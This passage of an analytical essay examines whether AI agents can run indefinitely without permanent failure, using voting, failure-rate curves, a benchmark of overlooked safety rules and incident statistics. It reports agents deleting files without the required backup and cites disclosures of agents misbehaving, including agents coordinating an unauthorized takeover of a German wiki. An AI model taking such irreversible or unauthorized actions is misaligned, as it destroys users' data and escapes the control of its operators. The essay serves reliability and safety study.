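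The next table shows why. It gives the chance of accepting a version with a true average gain of 0.1 when the gate may use at most 512 test cases. The last column is the highest chance any valid test could achieve.

| Attempt | Test used in the experiment | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Wu, Yin and colleagues also ran a real training process twice on an image classifier. The gate accepted the first new version, which raised accuracy on separate test images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the second, which was only 0.04 percentage points better on those images. These two attempts show that the procedure can be carried out on a real model, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would perform over a long run.

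### When the improvements have to stop

A lifetime budget eventually ends the improvements if each attempt can provide only a limited amount of evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues set this limit by assuming that no test result is ever more than C times as likely for a good version as for a useless one. The chance of accepting a good version at attempt k is then at most C × αₖ. Adding up these chances shows that the system accepts at most C × 5% good versions on average over an endless run, so with probability 1 it accepts only finitely many. This holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including the slower ones that Scrivens's theorem does not cover.

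The improvements must eventually stop, but the proof gives no useful estimate of when. For 512 test cases that each come out as +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴), so the bound on the number of improvements can be far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

They need not stop if the system may collect more evidence as it goes on. With a fixed-size test, a version with an average gain of μ has at least a 90% chance of acceptance if the number of test cases exceeds:

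(2/μ²) × (√(log(1/αₖ)) + √(log 10))²

For a gain of 0.1, this comes to about 2,400 cases at the first attempt and about 9,900 at the millionth, when the allowed error is one in 20 trillion. The allowed error has shrunk by a factor of 500 billion, but the number of cases needed has only quadrupled, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error.

The same remedy works for Scrivens's classifiers. In the bell-curve example, the gate uses one measurement per proposal. If it could average 23 independent measurements, the safe and unsafe averages would be 4.8 standard deviations apart instead of one. With a false-acceptance rate of one in a million, the gate would then accept about 52% of safe proposals, slightly more than the 50% assumed for the verifier. Scrivens's extension of the theorem to changing conditions rules this out by assuming a fixed limit on how distinguishable safe and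 unsafe proposals are. The gate would need tests that revealed something new about the proposal, since rereading the same features wouldn't help.

The amount of evidence needed grows again if the improvements get smaller. In the version that Wu, Yin and colleagues analyse, performance is a score between 0 and 1, which can rise by 0.1 at most ten times. For the score to keep rising for ever, the gains must shrink towards zero, and a gain one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many test cases to detect. A system can therefore keep its chance of detecting a gain constant while the number of test cases per unit of improvement grows without limit. This is much less of a problem for a system that only needs to keep working.

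### Repeating a step until the answer is clear

A system that only has to keep working can use redundancy to make each step safer. If the booking service had several backups that each failed independently with probability 1%, it would be lost only when all of them failed at the same disturbance. If the operators allowed a risk of 0.01/(n(n+1)) at the nth disturbance, they would need two backups at the first and eight at the millionth. Each extra backup divides the risk by 100, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of disturbances.

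An AI agent can do something similar with its decisions by answering the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability a, and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case.

Consider any series of votes in which the wrong answer wins. It contains j right votes and j + k wrong ones, for some number j, so its probability is aʲ(1 − a)ʲ⁺ᵏ. If we swap every vote, we get a series in which the right answer wins, with probability aʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − a)ʲ. Whatever j is, the losing series is ((1 − a)/a)ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio therefore holds for the total chances of a wrong and a right result:

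P(wrong result)/P(right result) = ((1 − a)/a)ᵏ

This has the same form as the gambler's ruin formula, with the lead in votes as the margin. If a is 90%, the chance of a wrong result is 1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

To keep the total risk over a million steps to 1%, each step can have an error rate of at most one in 100 million. A lead of eight votes isn't enough, because its error rate is about one in 43 million (9⁸ is about 43 million). A lead of nine (k = 9) lowers the error rate to about one in 390 million and the total risk to about 0.26%. Each vote adds 0.8 to the right answer's lead on average, so a decision takes only about 11 votes.

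A billion steps would need k = 12, and a trillion would need k = 15. For an endless run, the lead can keep growing. If the allowed risk at step n is 0.01/(n(n+1)), the lead would have to be 15 votes at the millionth step and 28 at the trillionth. The agent could run forever with a total risk of at most 1%, although each decision would slowly require more votes. So a minimum risk for each attempt at a step doesn't imply a minimum risk for the step itself.

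The accuracy of each vote matters much more than the length of the run. If each vote is right only 60% of the time, a run of a million steps needs a lead of 46 votes, which takes about 230 votes per decision to reach. If each vote is right only 50% of the time, no lead is large enough.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used this kind of voting to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the researchers gave the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy and the current position and asked it for one move. The system threw away answers that were too long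 or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confused reasoning, and accepted a move once it led by three votes.

The model got about 0.2% of single moves wrong. If the errors were independent, the formula gives an error rate of roughly one in 100 million per step when the winning answer must lead by three votes, and a total risk of about 1%, so a perfect run was the expected result. But the puzzle suits voting unusually well, because every position has one correct next move, the strategy was known in advance, and answers had no effect until the vote was over. The booking agent can use a vote to decide whether to restore a backup, but the restoration may still fail.

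### Errors that every vote shares

Voting fails when the votes are wrong for the same reason. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time at most steps, but at one step in 100,000 some feature of the question misleads it so that only 40% of its answers are right. Waiting for a lead of nine votes gives the wrong answer at such a step about 97.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a single vote. A run of a million steps contains about ten of these steps on average, so its chance of finishing without an error is about 0.006%. Increasing the required lead, k, makes errors at those steps even more likely.

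A single false input can have the same effect. If a monitoring tool reports that a corrupted backup is intact, every copy of the booking agent will read the same report and may vote to delete the original. Different models with different sources of information would share fewer errors, but some cause might still mislead them all. If each such mistake is fatal and the chance of one never falls below some fixed level, extra votes can't prevent eventual failure in an endless run, just as extra backups can't if a single event could destroy every copy.

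## Do real AI agents fail at a steady rate per step, and can the rate be measured?

The booking service's 1% risk was an invented number, and a real operator would want a measured one. Researchers have published rates at which AI agents fail tasks and break rules. Neither rate measures how often a system becomes lost, because an agent that fails a task can usually try again, and one that breaks a rule may do no lasting harm. No study from 2026 appears to have measured how often agents destroy the last way back to a home state. The published rates still give some idea of whether agents' failures come steadily, become rarer or occur in clusters.

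### Safety rules that agents overlook

The closest measurement comes from Shen and colleagues, who also proved the result about minimum risks at each step. In one test, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. After 84 messages of harmless conversation on unrelated subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup again. An agent that deletes the file without backing it up completes the task but destroys the only copy.

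The benchmark has 103 such cases, which involve files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. Each case has four versions, because the conversation before the final request is either short or long (about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process), and the final request either repeats the safety rule or leaves it out. Shen and colleagues ran every version five times on each of seven models. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the conversation was long and the rule wasn't repeated, compared with about 1% of runs in the other three versions.

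Their main measure, GHOST, counts the pairs of long-conversation runs in which the agent completed the task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. The table also shows how often agents completed the task unsafely without the reminder, before and after Shen and colleagues added a guard.

| Model | GHOST rate | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 12.4% | 0% |
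| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.8% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% |

Without the guard, Llama completed only 3.5% of the tasks safely and made no useful progress on half of them, so its fairly low GHOST rate does not show that it is safe.

The guard uses a language model to record each safety rule when the user states it and to restore the rule when a related task resumes. A fixed program then checks every proposed action against the restored rules before the action takes effect.

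An agent can break a rule in this benchmark and still recover. A run counts as unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage, although the repair would satisfy a recoverability requirement. The rates also combine 11 kinds of rule without separating those that keep recovery possible, such as the backup rule.

An average failure rate of 11.5% could mean that the agent has the same chance of failing at every job, or that it always fails at a few jobs and never at the others. The difference matters for an agent that repeats one job. If each repetition carried an independent 11.5% risk, the agent would have about a 29% chance of completing ten repetitions without a failure. If it always failed at 11.5% of jobs and never at the rest, that chance would be 88.5% for a job chosen at random.

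The results suggest that failures cluster in particular cases. Shen and colleagues' 95% interval for GPT-5.5's GHOST rate is 6.4% to 17.1%, which allows for similarity between repetitions of the same case. The interval would be about half as wide if all 515 pairs of runs had been independent.

The experiment tests each rule once, after a conversation of a set length, so it doesn't show how the risk changes over a long run. Suppose the risk stays above some fixed level whenever the history exceeds a certain length, and the agent keeps working with a history that long. Then, by Shen and colleagues' result about minimum risks, the agent is certain to break a rule eventually. The result may not apply if the operators clear the history or restate the rules.

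### The half-life proposal

Far more data exist on failed tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares agents' success with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A half-life of 59 minutes means a risk of about 1.2% per minute, which is close to a constant 1% risk per step if a step is one minute of human work.

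If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough because the data were noisy. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

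Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, to METR's data. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at a task of length t is:

2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, which suggests that people who get through the early part of a task are less likely to fail later.

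METR uses another two-parameter curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better. The table compares all three curves for a model with a given 50% horizon. I set the log-logistic curve's 80% horizon to a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93.3% | 84.0% | 90.9% |
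| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 times the horizon | Practically 0 | 0.002% | 1.0% |

A falling failure rate makes long runs much more likely to succeed, but the chance of success still approaches zero in all three curves. The failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t in the log-logistic curve, and more slowly in the Weibull curve. By the product criterion, neither rate shrinks fast enough to leave a chance of lasting forever.

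### Falling rates and mixed tasks

The measured failure rate can fall as tasks get longer even if the rate stays constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with constant rates in both groups. The overall success rate drops by 28% between tasks of negligible length and one-hour tasks. Between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks it drops by only 7%, because almost all the remaining successes are in the easier group. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would therefore show a falling failure rate. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

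Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide further evidence. With a constant rate, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. For a general k, two successes are as likely as one success at a task 2^(1/k) times as long, or about 3.2 times for k = 0.6 and 1.4 times for k = 2. Comparing the rate of double successes with the success curve for single runs therefore gives an estimate of k.

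Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data. In the main analyses, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling failure rate. In the older set, the intervals for all five leading models lay entirely in the range that indicates a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, nine of the ten leading models had intervals entirely in the rising range in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

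These estimates assume that repeated runs of a task are independent and that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The second assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length. An apparent rise in the failure rate could mean that mistakes accumulate, or that the difficulty of tasks for an AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

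The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases where a model attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A model's failures seem to depend heavily on the task, as they did in the GHOST experiment. This also limits how much voting among a model's own answers can help.

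An experimenter can avoid human time altogether by recording what happens at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for runs of up to 20 steps. At each step, it estimates the chance that an agent that has not yet made a claim will decide to make one. To measure permanent loss in the same way, a tester could copy the agent's simulated surroundings after every step and try the recovery policy on the copy.

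### How well do the measured rates carry over?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's November 2026 results, the 50% horizon of public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. With a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a minute and a half.

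The choice of curve therefore matters most at the high success rates that a recoverability requirement is likely to set. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), cautions that its tasks were too few to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Suppose the trend continued forever and a service always used the latest model. Its failure rate per hour of human work would halve every 3.6 months, which is fast enough for the risks to have a finite sum. But if the service started with a half-life of 27 hours and did one human-hour of work every hour, that sum would be about 97. If every failure were fatal, the service's chance of lasting forever would be less than 10⁻⁴².

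Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

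Benchmarks may also be easier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An operator who took a failure rate from the benchmark could therefore greatly underestimate the rate in real use.

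### Incident reports without a number of runs

Incident reports concern real systems and can include serious harm. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 in all (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

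Turning the nineteen incidents into a rate requires the number of runs they came from, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have published. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, and about one in 53 million if there were a billion.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, because the episode was similar to cases it had already shared. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

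The wiki episode could count as one incident or as thousands of failed runs. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes thousands of agents coordinating with one another, so treating the runs as independent would be wrong in either case.

### When the rate is unknown

Operators who can't measure q might treat it as uncertain. Suppose they consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and that the system has the same chance q of surviving each step, independently of the others. Its overall chance of surviving n steps is the average of qⁿ over all possible values of q:

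∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1)

This is less than 1% after 100 steps, whereas a system with q known to be 0.99 has a 37% chance of surviving that long. Beyond about 640 steps, the system with the unknown q is more likely to survive. After a million steps, its chance is one in a million, compared with about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ for q fixed at 0.99. The unknown q eventually gives the higher chance against any fixed q below 1, because qⁿ eventually shrinks much faster than 1/(n + 1).

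The averages combine very different systems. Those with a low q are lost early, so the survivors are increasingly those with a q close to 1. After n steps without a loss, the estimated risk at the next step is 1/(n + 2). This gives the same risks, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as the earlier example of a system whose risk shrinks too slowly. Here the estimate falls because the operators become more confident that the system was safe all along, not because the system improves.

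The chance of surviving forever is still zero, because any system with q below 1 is certain to be lost eventually and the operators assign zero probability to q = 1.

### How much a clean record proves

Operators may prefer to rely on a test record. If each step carries the same independent risk p, the chance of n steps without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A higher p would make a record of n steps without a loss even less likely, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p after such a record.

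This is a weak guarantee for the future. If the risk really is 3/n, the system has a 95% chance of being lost within the next n steps. So a year-long clean record can't rule out, at this level of confidence, that the system will probably be lost in the following year.

To show with 95% confidence that the risk over some future period is at most 1%, operators need a record without a loss that is about 300 times as long as that period. For a year of service, they would have to run one system for 300 years or 300 similar systems for a year. Showing that the rate is at most one loss per 10,000 system-years would take 30,000 system-years without a loss. No finite record can establish a limit below 1 on the total risk of an endless run, because it can't rule out a small constant risk.

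The original booking service is certain to be lost eventually, but it has about a 93% chance of passing a shorter, month-long test. Testing its recovery probability directly is also slow, because showing with 95% confidence that one state has a recovery probability of at least 99% takes 299 successful recoveries in a row from copies of that state.

The upper bound on GPT-5.5's violation rate in the guarded GHOST runs also depends heavily on whether the runs are independent. If all 515 runs without a violation were independent, the bound would be about 0.6%. If repeating a case gave no new information, only the 103 different cases would count, and the bound would be 2.9%.

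### The probability of perfection

We can infer more about the future from a system's record if there is some chance that the system has no fatal flaw. Software reliability researchers, including Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, call this chance the probability of perfection. Perfection means only that the software will never fail in the way under consideration, however long it runs. Evidence of perfection can come from a simple design or a formal proof.

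Let c be the probability of perfection, and suppose that every value of q is equally likely if the system is flawed. Its chance of surviving n steps is then:

c + (1 − c)/(n + 1)

The chance of no failure never falls below c. With c at 10%, it is about 10.1% after 1,000 steps. The total risk is 90% rather than 100% because doubt about whether a flaw exists, like doubt about whether a single proof is correct, does not build up with each step.

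A probability of perfection also helps operators to draw conclusions from a clean record. Suppose a flawed system has a chance y of surviving n steps, and therefore y² of surviving 2n. After n steps without a loss, the chance of surviving n more is:

(c + (1 − c)y²)/(c + (1 − c)y)

The operators don't know y, so they can assume the value that makes the result lowest. If c, the probability of perfection, is 50%, that value is about 0.41, and the chance of surviving the next n steps is still 83%. The minimum is 48% if c is 10%, and 97% if c is 90%. If c is zero, the formula reduces to y, which could be close to zero. If the operators are uncertain about y, the true figure is no lower than these minimums, because the average of y² is at least the square of the average of y.

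These minimums apply only to a future as long as the record. Over an endless future, the guaranteed chance of survival falls back to c, because a flaw may be too rare to have shown up so far.

Few people would give a large language model much chance of being perfect, but a small component might have a good chance. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems with a complex main channel and a simple backup, such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. If the main channel fails on a fraction f of demands and the backup has a probability b of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most f × b. Over an endless run, the main channel will probably fail many times, but the chance that both ever fail together is still at most b.

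For the booking service, the simple component might be a storage system that blocks the deletion of recent backups, even if the agent requests it. If the operators are 99% sure both that this system is perfect and that a surviving backup always allows recovery, the total risk is at most 1%. The guard in the GHOST experiment is a less promising candidate because, although its final check is a fixed program, it relies on a language model to identify each rule and restore it at the right time. Four of the seven models still had unsafe runs with the guard.

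### When a good record stops counting

All these calculations assume that future steps resemble past ones. A company could run 1,000 copies of the booking service for a month and collect 83 years of operating data, but the test would miss any fault that takes a year to develop. In the GHOST experiment, GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe runs without a reminder was 1% after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. Thousands of tests with short conversations could have measured the 1% rate precisely without revealing the higher rate after long ones.

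The copies would also share a model, software and suppliers. Suppose a shared flaw has a 1% chance of destroying every copy in the next year. Each of 10,000 copies then has a 1% risk of being destroyed. If they failed independently at that rate, about 100 would be lost, but the shared flaw would probably destroy none and might destroy them all. A year without losses would therefore be weak evidence against a shared flaw, even though it added 10,000 system-years to the record.

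Updates shorten the record that applies to the current system. If the company replaces the model every month, no copy of any version runs for more than about 720 hours, so the 3/n bound for that copy cannot fall below about 0.4% per hour. The record of earlier versions still counts to some extent, but only if the update has not changed whatever made them safe. As Banerjee and Raju point out, the risk also depends on the data, hardware and circumstances of use, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

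A record may also look clean because nobody has noticed the failures. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months later. Similarly, a booking service can run for months after its last backup has become unreadable, with no visible sign that a serious fault would be permanent. Its operators can count a month as free of loss only if they have tested that the backups still worked.
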